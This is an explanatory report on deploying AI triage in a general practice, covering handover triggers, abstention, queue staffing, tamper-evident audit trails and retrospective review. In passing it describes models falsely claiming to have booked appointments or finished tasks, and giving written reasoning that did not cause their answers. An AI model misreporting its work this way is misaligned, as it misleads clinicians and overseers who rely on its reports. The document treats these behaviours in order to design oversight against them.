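Safety-net advice relies on the patient to act on it, so the practice can also get back in touch at a set time. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Perioperative nursing process-oriented bundled interventions and digital monitoring*, propose this for wound infections after surgery. Patients at moderate risk would be contacted by phone or app after 48 to 72 hours, and those at high risk after 24 to 48 hours. The high-risk group includes people with cognitive impairment, poor ability to look after themselves or little support at home. The schedule has not been tested by Yang, Yao and colleagues, but the idea is easy to apply to triage. The practice could message every sore-throat patient after two days and pass anyone who reports feeling worse to staff. Patients who don't reply may not have recovered, so staff should phone those who live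 alone or have memory problems.

Repeat contact should also count as a red flag, even if each message looks harmless. The sore-throat sheet already excludes anyone who has contacted the practice about the same illness. To detect repeat contact, the system has to search records of phone calls and NHS 111 reports as well as online forms. It should match by patient rather than by complaint, because someone who wrote about a sore throat on Monday may write about a rash on Wednesday. The practice can choose the time limit by counting, in its past requests, how many patients who made a second contact within three, seven or 14 days went on to need emergency care.

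## Handing over cases the protocol does not cover

A request may be unsuitable for the system even if it contains no red flag. The patient may be pregnant, or may ask about a problem that none of the practice's sheets covers. The system then has to stop and pass the case to a member of staff, who needs to know about it, have time for it and be able to see what the patient wrote.

### What makes the system stop

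| Trigger | Example | How the software can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The sheet excludes the patient | A pregnant patient asks for a blood-pressure check | It checks the record and asks the patient |
| A record is missing | The patient says the doctor wants to see her again, but the record has no such instruction | It searches the record and finds nothing |
| No safe slot is free | The nurse's first free appointment is after the latest safe date | It compares two dates |
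| The patient wants a person | "Can someone just ring me?" | A button catches some of these requests, but the rest are in free text |
| Answers contradict each other | A patient with a sore throat says he takes no medicines, but his record lists carbimazole | It compares fixed answers with the record, but has to interpret free text |
| No protocol matches | A patient mentions a sore throat but is mainly worried about a lump in her neck | It has to recognise that none of its sheets fits |
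| Confidence is low | "Throat's been funny since the new inhaler" | It has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong |

Simple rules can check for the first three triggers, and staff can test those rules with invented patients and dates. The next two are partly testable. The last two require the system to detect gaps in its own knowledge, which is much harder to build and test.

The practice should therefore use fixed rules for as many handovers as it can. It can put a "speak to a person" button on every screen and ask every patient, "Is there anything else you want help with?" Anyone who answers yes goes to staff. This will send some simple requests to a receptionist, but it doesn't depend on a model to flag the lump.

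### Acting only on the surest cases

For the remaining cases, the usual method is selective prediction. The system gives each decision a confidence score, acts if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains and hands the case to staff. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making mistakes and rejecting cases. If a handover takes *h* minutes and the partners consider a wrong disposition as bad as losing *m* minutes of clinician time, the system should hand over whenever the chance of a mistake is greater than *h* ÷ *m*. For example, if a handover takes six minutes and a wrong disposition is as bad as losing ten hours, the cut-off is 6 ÷ 600, or 1 per cent.

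*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system handles and risk as the share of those cases it gets wrong. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage and, if the confidence score is reliable, also reduces risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports three useful points on such a curve from a test of 1,218 prompts.

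| Answers accepted | Number | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| The most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| The most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0%, but the true rate could be about 0.7% |

The least confident fifth of the answers (243) contained 64 of the 89 errors. About one in four of these answers was wrong, and handing them all over would have removed most of the errors. The practice can draw its own curve from silent running, and should draw one for each kind of request.

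The curve only falls like this if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated score, where answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time, may not do this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve perfect calibration by reporting its overall accuracy every time. If a triage system is right in 95 per cent of cases and always reports 95 per cent confidence, its score is calibrated but doesn't help the practice choose which cases to hand over.

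### Why a language model's stated confidence is a weak signal

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Only GPT-5 was comparatively well calibrated. It answered 82 to 84 per cent of questions correctly, and its stated confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy.

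The researchers also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and these hardly changed the models' accuracy. This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the researchers hadn't removed any details. In a harder test, they replaced the correct answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence.

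*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which the models rarely chose "I abstain", even when the researchers hid the question itself. An exam may encourage guessing in a way that a patient's message does not, but a practice would still not want software that assigns a triage level when the form is blank.

How the choices are presented to the model seems to matter a good deal. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that removing key facts from medical exam questions increased models' uncertainty much less than adding an explicit option to abstain. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. The practice should therefore include "send to staff" in the model's list of possible dispositions.

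Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer rather than its self-reported confidence. They used questions with known answers to choose a cut-off, so that the set of answers passing it would contain the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. In triage, the system could act if the set contained only "pharmacy" and hand over the case if it also contained "same-day appointment". A practice would need a much stricter target than 90 per cent, and the guarantee would still not cover an unusual patient, because it is an average over cases like those used to choose the cut-off.

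The practice most needs the system to hand over unusual patients. Maximin Lange, a researcher who tested models with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a recommendation for a patient unlike any in a model's training data would carry the same confidence score as one for a textbook case. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of uncertainty measures also depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A confidence threshold that works for messages about blood pressure may therefore fail for messages about sore throats.

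*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two gave better confidence estimates than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. So a practice can't assume that an accurate or new model gives a useful confidence score.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends checking whether the cases on which a model abstains contain more errors, which can be done by comparing error rates above and below the confidence threshold. If they don't, the system is sending staff a more or less random selection of patients. The paper also notes that a wrong but definite answer gives no signal to send the case to a physician. Low confidence should therefore only be an extra reason to stop, and a high score must not override an exclusion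 or a missing record.

### Asking another question

A system that is unsure can also ask the patient for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models choose sensibly between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact, and passing the case to a clinician. It used 200 test cases, made by presenting each of 50 synthetic patients with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their information revealed. The models did not know how much was hidden.

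Given the same information, at least two of the Qwen, Gemini and GPT models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. When given all the available information, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92 per cent of cases, while Qwen requested more in half of them. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a practice's workload, even if both were equally accurate.

Yang and Wu also compared how Qwen did with the option to ask and when it could only decide or abstain. Adding the option to ask reduced its correct decisions from 105 to 78 but its wrong ones only from 32 to 30, so the share of its decisions that were wrong rose from 23 to 28 per cent. Asking did help in some cases, and with full information Qwen made fewer wrong decisions when it had the option. The study had no agreed answer for when a model should ask or defer, so it can't show which model behaved best.

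This supports the one-repeat limit already in the practice's sheets, because a model that keeps asking can delay a patient without getting closer to the right disposition.

Clinicians also sometimes decline to choose an urgency when they have only text to go on. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician marked 6 of 16 sampled triage cases as "deferred" instead of choosing an urgency. The model deferred in 4 of the full set of 60 cases. In one case, the model chose the officially correct urgency, but the clinician thought it was too early to tell.

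### The queue nobody watched

When the AI stops at a case its protocol does not cover, the patient is protected only if someone picks up the case. Otherwise it can get lost, as orders did in the "unknown queue" of the US Department of Veterans Affairs' new health record software, which used no AI. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2022) explains how this happened at the hospital in Spokane.

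A clinician ordering a scan or a follow-up had to choose a location from a drop-down list, which included locations the software could not match to that type of order. If the clinician chose one of these, the software accepted the order without warning and put it in a queue that hospital staff couldn't see. A VA briefing compared this to a post office stuffing "undeliverable mail behind a bush". The clinician thought the order had gone through, but the department meant to act on it never received it.

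Between October 2020 and June 2021, 11,043 orders went into the queue, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. VA reviewers assessed 1,286 cases and found 149 adverse events: 2 of major harm, 52 of moderate harm and 95 of minor harm. News reports often treat this count of events as a count of patients. In one of the two major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless patient who had recently screened positive for suicide risk, but nobody booked it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient rang a crisis line with a plan to harm himself and was admitted to hospital.

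VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report. He blamed unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, such as data entry mistakes, and argued that the radiology orders should not have counted as unfilled. Radiology staff with a certain level of access could find those orders elsewhere in the system, but the inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with each one. They also noted that the old software rejected invalid orders and warned the clinician. This seems the stronger argument, since people will always choose some wrong items from a list and the old software caught the mistake at once.

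Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The supplier did not add a warning about the queue until February 2022, and VA staff could not list the orders in it themselves until March. In June 2022 the official in charge told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning, across six medical centres. The VA Office of Inspector General later closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue, recording it as implemented. It also closed its recommendation about why the supplier had not told VA of the queue, but recorded that one as not implemented.

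The invented practice can guard against this with a daily count. Suppose 500 requests arrive. If the system settles 75, staff close 400 and 25 remain open under a named person, every request is accounted for. If the figures add up to 497, three requests are missing and someone has to find them before going home. The count should include people who stopped halfway through the questions, since the software can't distinguish a patient who is too ill to finish a form from one who lost interest.

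### Who takes over, and by when

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes handover as people taking over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person taking over must understand the situation and have the authority and time to act. In a hiring system to which the paper applied its framework, two people were formally responsible for oversight, which created a risk that each would leave it to the other. The practice therefore assigns each case to one role at a time and names the person who fills that role on each shift.

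The time limits below are only examples. They run during opening hours.

| Reason for handover | Who receives it | Time limit | If nobody has acted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag for an emergency | Duty GP | 15 minutes | An alarm goes to a second GP and the practice manager, who ring the patient |
| Other red flag, or a contradictory answer to a safety question | Duty nurse | 2 hours | The case goes to the duty GP, who rings the patient the same day |
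| Minor complaint with no matching sheet, or low confidence | Triage nurse | 4 hours | The booking software gives the patient a reserved same-day appointment |
| Missing record, or no safe slot | Receptionist, who can ask a GP | 1 working day | The booking software gives the patient a reserved appointment before the latest safe date, or within a week if there is no date |
| Request for a person | Receptionist | 2 hours | The case goes to the triage nurse, who rings the patient |

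A patient with an emergency red flag is told to call 999 immediately, and the call within 15 minutes is to check that they have done so. At 7.40 in the evening, when the practice is closed, nobody will ring within 15 minutes or two hours. The system must tell patients this plainly and direct anyone with a red flag to 999 or 111. The duty GP starts the next morning with the overnight list.

The last column matters most. When a time limit passes, the patient must move to a safer disposition than they would otherwise have had, and never stay in the queue. The booking software applies this as a fixed rule, without the language model. If the reserved appointments run out, the software alerts a partner and tells waiting patients how to get help elsewhere. This is a poor substitute because it relies on patients to act, so the practice should treat every day it happens as an incident.

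### What staff and the patient see

Suppose the man with the new blood-pressure tablet sends his message on Tuesday about feeling sick and light-headed. The nurse who receives his case sees a one-screen summary:

- his own words, unedited;
- the reason the system stopped, and the time by which she must act;
- his relevant record: aged 58, a thiazide started four weeks ago, no blood test since;
- the questions he has answered, and those nobody has asked, such as whether he is confused or vomiting;
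- what the system has done, which is to leave Thursday's appointment in place;
- what it has told him.

The nurse's screen shows the patient's own words first, because a summary written by a model can leave out the detail that matters. The nurse can open the full transcript with one click. The screen doesn't show the system's provisional disposition, since the nurse might adopt it without thinking. The summary also has to reach everyone who will decide on the patient's care. In the Boston clinic study, when a trainee doctor saw the patient, Brodeur and colleagues sent the transcript to the trainee but not to the senior physician who had to oversee the final plan.

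The patient gets a message that a clinician wrote in advance: "A nurse will ring you by 11.30. Your appointment on Thursday has not changed. If you faint, become confused or feel much worse, call 999." The message gives a time so that the patient knows when to ring the practice if the nurse hasn't called. A message that only thanked the patient for the request would repeat the fault in Spokane, where the software indicated to clinicians that all was well.

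### Staffing the queue

The practice receives 10,000 requests a month, or about 500 per working day. Only about 100 of those currently go through the system, and staff handle the rest as before. If clinicians need six minutes for each escalated case, the escalation rate determines how much of their time the system takes.

| Requests through the system each day | Escalated | Cases for clinicians | Clinician time |
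|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 2.5 hours |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 5 hours |
| 500 | 25% | 125 | 12.5 hours |

If the practice put all 500 through the system, a 25 per cent escalation rate would keep two clinicians busy for more than six hours each. Prior review would take even longer, because approving the other 375 at a minute each would add 6.25 hours.

These totals assume that cases arrive evenly, but they don't. If cases take six minutes on average, one clinician can handle ten an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times six minutes, where *u* is the share of the clinician's time that is busy. The wait is 24 minutes with eight cases an hour, 54 minutes with nine, and nearly two hours with nine and a half. A practice that staffs its queue for the average day will therefore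 miss its time limits on many Monday mornings. It needs spare capacity, even though this will seem wasteful on quiet days.

Loosening the triggers is the quickest way to relieve a full queue. Cutting escalation from 25 to 10 per cent of 500 requests a day would immediately save 7.5 clinician hours daily. The harm would come later, to patients whom nobody in the practice had seen, and might be hard to trace back to the change. Lowering the confidence threshold is especially tempting because it means changing only one setting, but the first cases to leave the queue would be some of those the system is least sure about. In the test of 1,218 prompts, accepting the last fifth of answers would have raised errors from 25 to 89.

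Staff can also make the process less strict without changing the software, by spending three minutes on a case instead of six. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly instead of examining it. A target for clearing the queue could reward staff for the same thing here.

The practice doesn't let whoever runs the queue change the triggers. Any change creates a new version of the protocol, which needs the clinical owner's approval and fresh tests. The queue manager can call in another clinician or look at why cases are arriving. If 40 of 125 escalations happen because doctors ordered a review without recording it properly, a compulsory field on the doctor's screen would save four hours a day without changing any triggers.

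## Keeping an audit trail

Suppose the man with the new blood-pressure tablet complains in December. He says he told the practice in September that the tablet was making him ill, but it gave him a routine appointment anyway and nobody rang him when promised. The nurse on duty that day has since left, and the supplier has replaced the language model. To answer him, the practice needs an audit trail, a time-stamped record from which a reviewer can reconstruct what information the system had, what it did and what it handed over.

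### From the complaint to the record

An investigator will want to know what the man said, which versions of the protocol and model handled his request, which rules it triggered, what the system booked, whom it notified and when, and whether anyone overrode it. The practice can use these questions to choose the record's fields. This is an invented record of his booking on Monday 14 September.

| Question | Field | Entry |
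|---|---|---|
| Which request is this? | Identifiers | Episode E-20417, decision D-1, and his patient number |
| What did the patient say? | Original message, 19:40 | "Dr Shah put me on a new blood pressure tablet and said to come back for a check." |
| | Safety questions and answers, 19:41 | Chest pain: no. Fainting: no. Sudden severe headache: no. Weakness on one side: no. |
| What did the system know? | Entries it read in his medical record | Thiazide started on 17 August; doctor's instruction to return for a blood-pressure check |
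| Which versions applied? | Release number | Release 7 |
| Which rules fired? | Rules and results | Red-flag check: nothing found. Inclusion rule: met. Exclusion rules: none applied. Latest safe date: 28 September. |
| What did it decide and book? | Disposition | Routine appointment with a nurse |
| | Slots offered | Wednesday 16 September at 14:20, Thursday 17 at 09:10, Monday 21 at 11:00 |
| | Appointment | A-88213, Thursday 17 September at 09:10; booking software confirmed it at 19:43 |
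| Whom did it tell, and when? | Messages | Confirmation with advice on what to do if he felt worse; reached his phone at 19:44 |
| Who overrode it? | Name, time and reason | Nobody |
| Is it finished? | Status | Open until the appointment takes place or staff close the request |

The record includes the slots he turned down because otherwise nobody could tell whether the system had offered him anything earlier. In *Equity at the point of care*, a proposal for auditing software used in obstetric emergencies, Gao and Xie (2026) similarly want any system that allocates scarce capacity to log the state of the queue and the rules it used to set priorities.

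The appointment field stays empty until the booking software returns an appointment number, because a language model can write "I've booked you in" when it has booked nothing. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising AI in hospitals that treats a model's text as an explanation and never as proof that a task is complete. Similarly, delivery of a text message to the man's phone doesn't prove that he has read it.

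At 9.30 on Tuesday, a patient asked to move his appointment and mentioned feeling sick and light-headed. The software locked the request and texted him that a nurse would call by 11.30. No nurse rang in time, so the case passed to the duty GP. She rang him at 11.52, arranged a blood test for that day, removed the lock at 12.05, and recorded her reason for removing it.

With both days' entries, the practice can answer the complaint. The man didn't mention feeling ill until Tuesday, and the call came 22 minutes late. The investigator can also see a problem the man didn't complain about. He may already have felt sick on Monday, but the blood-pressure sheet had no question about it.

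### Joining the entries and recording the versions

These events come from at least four pieces of software, which handle the conversation, the decision, the appointment book and the text messages, so each entry carries a shared identifier. The man's episode number covers everything from his first message to his appointment. Each decision also has its own number, such as D-2 for Tuesday's. If he moves his appointment, the new one gets a new number and a link to the old one. Without these identifiers, an investigator would have to match entries by name and time, and could easily mismatch them if one system's clock stayed on winter time.

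"Release 7" refers to an entry in a version register. The entry lists everything that could have changed the outcome: version 1.0 of the blood-pressure sheet, the red-flag list, the alert threshold, and the language model and its instructions (the prompt). It also records who approved the release, which tests it passed, and when it started and stopped. Gao and Xie similarly ask for a log of who changed a rule, when and why.

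The audit trail's entry for the model needs to include its exact version. Suppliers often offer a general name that always points to their newest model, so the same name can refer to different software in September and December. Wu and colleagues used one dated version, gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, throughout their tests. If a supplier won't provide or freeze an exact version, the practice can't know which system made a decision.

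Versions can also change during a conversation. If the heart-disease lead releases version 1.1 at noon, a patient who began answering at 11.58 finishes under version 1.0, and the software records this. If the lead withdrew version 1.0 because it was unsafe, the software stops the conversation and passes the patient to staff.

### Making later changes visible

Someone might alter the record after a complaint, so the practice uses append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. To correct a mistake, staff add a new entry that refers to the old one.

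A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. A toy version takes the time of the event as a number, adds 31 times the previous fingerprint, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. For the second entry below, 1,152 + 31 × 930 = 29,982, which leaves a remainder of 72.

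| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 11.52 to 11.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09.30: the software locks the request | 930 | 930 | 930 |
| 11.52: the duty GP rings the patient | 1152 | 72 | 42 |
| 12.05: the duty GP removes the lock | 1205 | 446 | 513 |

If a manager changes 11.52 to 11.22 to hide the late call, the second entry gives 42, which doesn't match the stored 72. If the manager replaces the 72 as well, the third entry no longer matches, so the manager would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. Even then, anyone outside the practice who had kept a copy of the final 446 could see that something had changed. Real systems use a much stronger calculation, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly construct a false entry with the same fingerprint.

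Wu and colleagues say that a chain makes tampering evident but cannot prevent it. Someone with enough access could cut off the latest entries, or replace both the log and the program that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the institution to send the latest fingerprint to an outside witness regularly, use write-once storage, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. The invented practice could send its fingerprint to the regional NHS body every night.

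A chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. If the GP had typed 11.22 herself, every fingerprint would still match, and the practice would need the phone system's log to find the error.

### Standard formats for health data

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging health data. It divides data into "resources", such as a patient or an appointment, and two types of resource serve as audit records.

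- AuditEvent records an action in a system: who or what acted, when, on which data, and whether the action succeeded. It covers reading as well as writing, so one AuditEvent would show that the AI system opened the man's medication list on Monday, and another that a receptionist opened it in December.
- Provenance records where a piece of data came from. For appointment A-88213, it would name the AI system as the agent, the practice on whose behalf it acted, and the doctor's instruction as the source. It can also carry a digital signature.

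If the practice keeps its records in FHIR formats, it can still read them after changing supplier. The basic FHIR standard doesn't prescribe how to record which protocol rule was triggered or which appointment slots the patient refused, so the practice needs its own decision record for these details, linked to the FHIR resources by the same identifiers.

Wu and colleagues also warn that health record software makers have broadly standardised read access but often restrict write access, which they negotiate with each customer. A buyer should therefore check that the AI system can write both the appointment and its Provenance entry into the practice's software.

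### Two designs from 2026

ClinGuard shows how these parts could work together. A language model proposes an action, and a separate program with fixed rules checks the model's permissions, the source of each claim, the relevant policy, whether anything is missing, and which person is responsible. The program then approves the action, sends it back for revision, or blocks it and alerts a person. It stores a fingerprint of the patient's data from before the proposal, so a reviewer can judge the decision by the data the system had at the time.

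In the worked example, the model proposes referring a hospital patient to a nursing facility without a required screening form. The record shows which rule the proposal failed and the rule's version, two facilities the system considered and why it rejected each, the instruction to get the form, and the task created for staff.

If ClinGuard can't write to its log, it does not authorise any action. The invented practice should copy this rule, because nobody can investigate a booking that has no record. But when the log fails, all 100 of the day's delegated requests will go to staff, who need to be ready to handle them.

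Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at Duke University, present ClinGuard as a proof of concept and claim no benefit to patients or staff. They tested it on synthetic and past hospital records by inserting five kinds of fault, such as a stale data snapshot or a half-finished task reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1 per cent of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4 per cent of 500 in the hospital records. The researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so these results mainly show that the checks work as written. No action in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms. A trial at Duke is planned, and three of the five researchers have applied for a patent.

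The second design is a single platform for all of a hospital's AI tools. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), three executives of the Indian company Instil-IT, propose it in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*. The platform checks each request for data against legal and hospital rules that staff have written as software. A logging component records the user's role, the purpose, the country whose law applies, and the AI components involved. The prototype keeps this log only in working memory, so it would be lost when the program stopped. The three plan an append-only log for real deployments.

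The paper's evidence is hard to interpret because the abstract describes synthetic data and simulated gains, while the results describe 18 months of use in three live hospital settings. The paper reports that the platform covers 95 per cent of the safeguards in an American health data rule, but the platform's triage model found only 61.5 per cent of the high-risk patients in synthetic data. A hospital could log every triage decision correctly and still send home the high-risk patients the model missed. Neither paper offers evidence that its design makes care safer.

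### What a log cannot show

A language model can write a reason for each decision in the audit trail, but that reason may have had little to do with the decision. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing a clinically meaningful detail in medical exam questions, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition. On average across 11 open models, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 per cent of cases. One model, asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, still reasoned about the acute form.

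Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent, so the unchanged answers were not necessarily wrong. The problem is the written reasoning, which would lead a reviewer who relied on it to believe that the model had considered facts it had apparently ignored. Corrupting that reasoning also left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the models hardly depended on it. These were mostly small models answering exam questions, and the rate ranged from 26 to 96 per cent, so the figure may not hold for a large model sorting patients' messages. The researchers couldn't measure the rate for the three commercial models they tested, because the reasoning text was unavailable.

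*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's explanation can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. It describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues that removes one reasoning step at a time and counts a step as a cause only if removing it changes the answer.

The invented practice avoids part of this problem because a rule engine chooses the disposition, so the rule that fired on Monday is the actual reason for the routine appointment. A language model checks free text, and the practice records the message, the output and the model version. It labels any explanation as text the model wrote. Staff could test whether "light-headed" triggered Tuesday's flag by removing the word and running the check again.

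Reviewers would have to run the model many times because a language model can give different answers to the same text, as the chatbot audit by Stamatis and colleagues showed. A rerun in December may differ from the original in September, even if the supplier still offers the old version. The practice therefore has to store each output when the model produces it.

A log also has no entries for patients who never reached the system, such as those who couldn't open the app or gave up on the phone queue, so they can't be distinguished in it from people who weren't ill. To find missed cases, Gao and Xie start with serious events, such as emergency operations and unplanned transfers to intensive care, add a random sample of other cases, and count how many had no earlier alert. The practice can do the same with its patients' emergency admissions, which it will also use when it reviews past decisions.

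### How long to keep the record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

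The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare organisations to have ways to "record and examine" activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. They must also review their logs regularly, though the rule doesn't specify how often, and keep the required documentation for six years. It is unclear whether this documentation includes every raw log, so a cautious organisation will keep all raw logs for six years too.

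The AI Act doesn't apply to an English practice that treats patients in England, and six months of logs would be too little anyway. Patients normally have 12 months to complain about NHS care and three years to claim for negligence, from the injury or from when they learned of it. The man complained within three months, but a patient whose missed follow-up led to a late cancer diagnosis might not complain for years.

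UK and EU data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. An audit trail can easily become a second copy of the medical record, open to engineers and suppliers who have no part in the patient's care.

- It stores the patient's words once, in the medical record. The log holds a pointer to them and their fingerprint, as ClinGuard's does. If the practice later has to delete the words, the chain remains intact.
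- It adds a secret random value to short answers before calculating their fingerprint. Otherwise anyone could try all 16 combinations of the four safety answers and see which one matched.
- It keeps the decision record and the version register for as long as the medical record, but deletes bulky technical logs, such as server timings, after 13 months.
- It gives staff only the parts they need. A receptionist can see that a case is open without reading the conversation.

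The practice should keep the patient's full message, even though a summary would take less space, because nobody could later tell from the summary alone what it had left out.

### Who reads it, and how often

The unknown queue in Spokane recorded every lost order, but hospital staff couldn't see it, so it protected no one. The practice therefore assigns someone to read each part of its audit trail. The intervals below are examples.

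| Reader | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether every request has an entry and an owner, and whether the fingerprints match | Every night |
| Reception lead | Open cases, missed time limits and texts that failed to arrive | Every working day |
| Clinical owner of each sheet | Overrides, removed locks and the reasons staff gave | Every week |
| Data protection lead | Who opened patients' records, and whether they had a reason to | Every month |
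| GP from another practice | One randomly chosen booking, from first message to outcome | Every three months |

Software has to do the nightly check because 2,000 delegated requests a month, at about a dozen entries each, produce about 24,000 entries. In Wu and colleagues' tests, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took less than a second. But software can't judge whether a nurse had a good reason to remove a lock, so the clinical owner reads the entries that record lock removals.

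Gao and Xie give each measure a named owner and a trigger for action. One measure is the share of alerts that someone acknowledged without then assessing the patient or starting treatment. The practice could decide that if more than 5 per cent of escalated cases miss their time limit in a week, the reception lead must report the cause to the partners within two working days.

A log with unusually few rejections or overrides also needs attention. ClinGuard's design calls for an immediate review if its checker starts approving everything when the rules haven't recently changed. Similarly, if a month passes without an override, the clinical owner should find out whether staff are still reading the cases.

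For the quarterly check, the visiting GP gets only a booking number and has an hour to answer the questions in the man's record. If she can't tell which version of the sheet applied or when the patient heard about the appointment, the practice adds the missing field and repeats the check with another booking.

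## Reviewing decisions after the event

The audit trail shows what the system did with a request. In retrospective review, clinicians use that record to judge whether it was right.

Suppose a GP reviews the case of the man with the new blood-pressure tablet, whose blood test showed low sodium. She notices that the blood-pressure sheet has no question about nausea or light-headedness. Other patients on the same kind of tablet could have the same problem, so she searches the audit trail and finds 60 whom the system booked without checking for these symptoms. A nurse phones all 60, and three need a blood test that day. The GP then adds the question to the sheet and sends the new version for testing.

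She found a pattern, corrected the protocol and recalled patients who were still at risk. A review cannot prevent the harm that first brings a fault to light, so she could do nothing about the days when the first man felt ill.

### How soon the review must happen

Suppose a wrong decision causes lasting harm after a time *h*, and clinicians review decisions at intervals of *r*. In the worst case, the system makes the mistake just after a review, so clinicians do not see it until *r* later. Reading the case then takes *d*, and reaching and treating the patient takes *c*. Treatment therefore comes in time only if *r* is less than *h* − *d* − *c*.

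The times below are only examples. A practice should use the shortest plausible time to harm, because an average would leave many patients unprotected.

| Error | Time to lasting harm | Time to read the case and treat the patient | Interval must be shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system books a follow-up after the latest safe date | 14 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| The system sends a patient with an early throat abscess to a pharmacy | 48 hours | 12 hours | 36 hours |
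| The system treats a heart attack as routine | 1 hour | 1 hour | No interval is short enough |

The second row rules out waiting until Monday to review Friday's sore throat cases. The third rules out retrospective review altogether, so the practice has to rely on its red-flag check or on a clinician's prior approval.

Even frequent review protects only the patients whose cases someone reads. If clinicians read a random tenth of decisions every day, they will miss about nine in ten mistakes. A random sample can show how often the system goes wrong, but finding every affected patient in time requires some check on every case, by software if clinicians can't do it.

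### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the practice extends the system to all 10,000 monthly requests. The system escalates a quarter of them and handles the other 7,500 without a clinician. GPs read a random 10 per cent of these, or 750, and find no errors.

If each decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of 750 correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)⁷⁵⁰. The upper limit for *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For a sample of *n* cases with no errors, the limit is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

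Here the limit is 3/750, or 0.4 per cent, which is 30 bad decisions among the 7,500. There may well be far fewer, but the sample can't rule out 30. Sampling the same percentage gives a smaller service no better assurance. If the system handled only 1,500 cases a month, a 10 per cent sample with no bad decisions would be 150 cases and the limit would be 2 per cent, which is again 30 bad decisions.

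*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, before accepting a report of no harm, how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If planted errors show that the GPs catch only 80 per cent, 750 reviews count as about 600, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. The practice can combine several months' reviews into a larger sample only if the system stays the same throughout. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 reviews with no errors found, which at 750 a month means four months without a new release.

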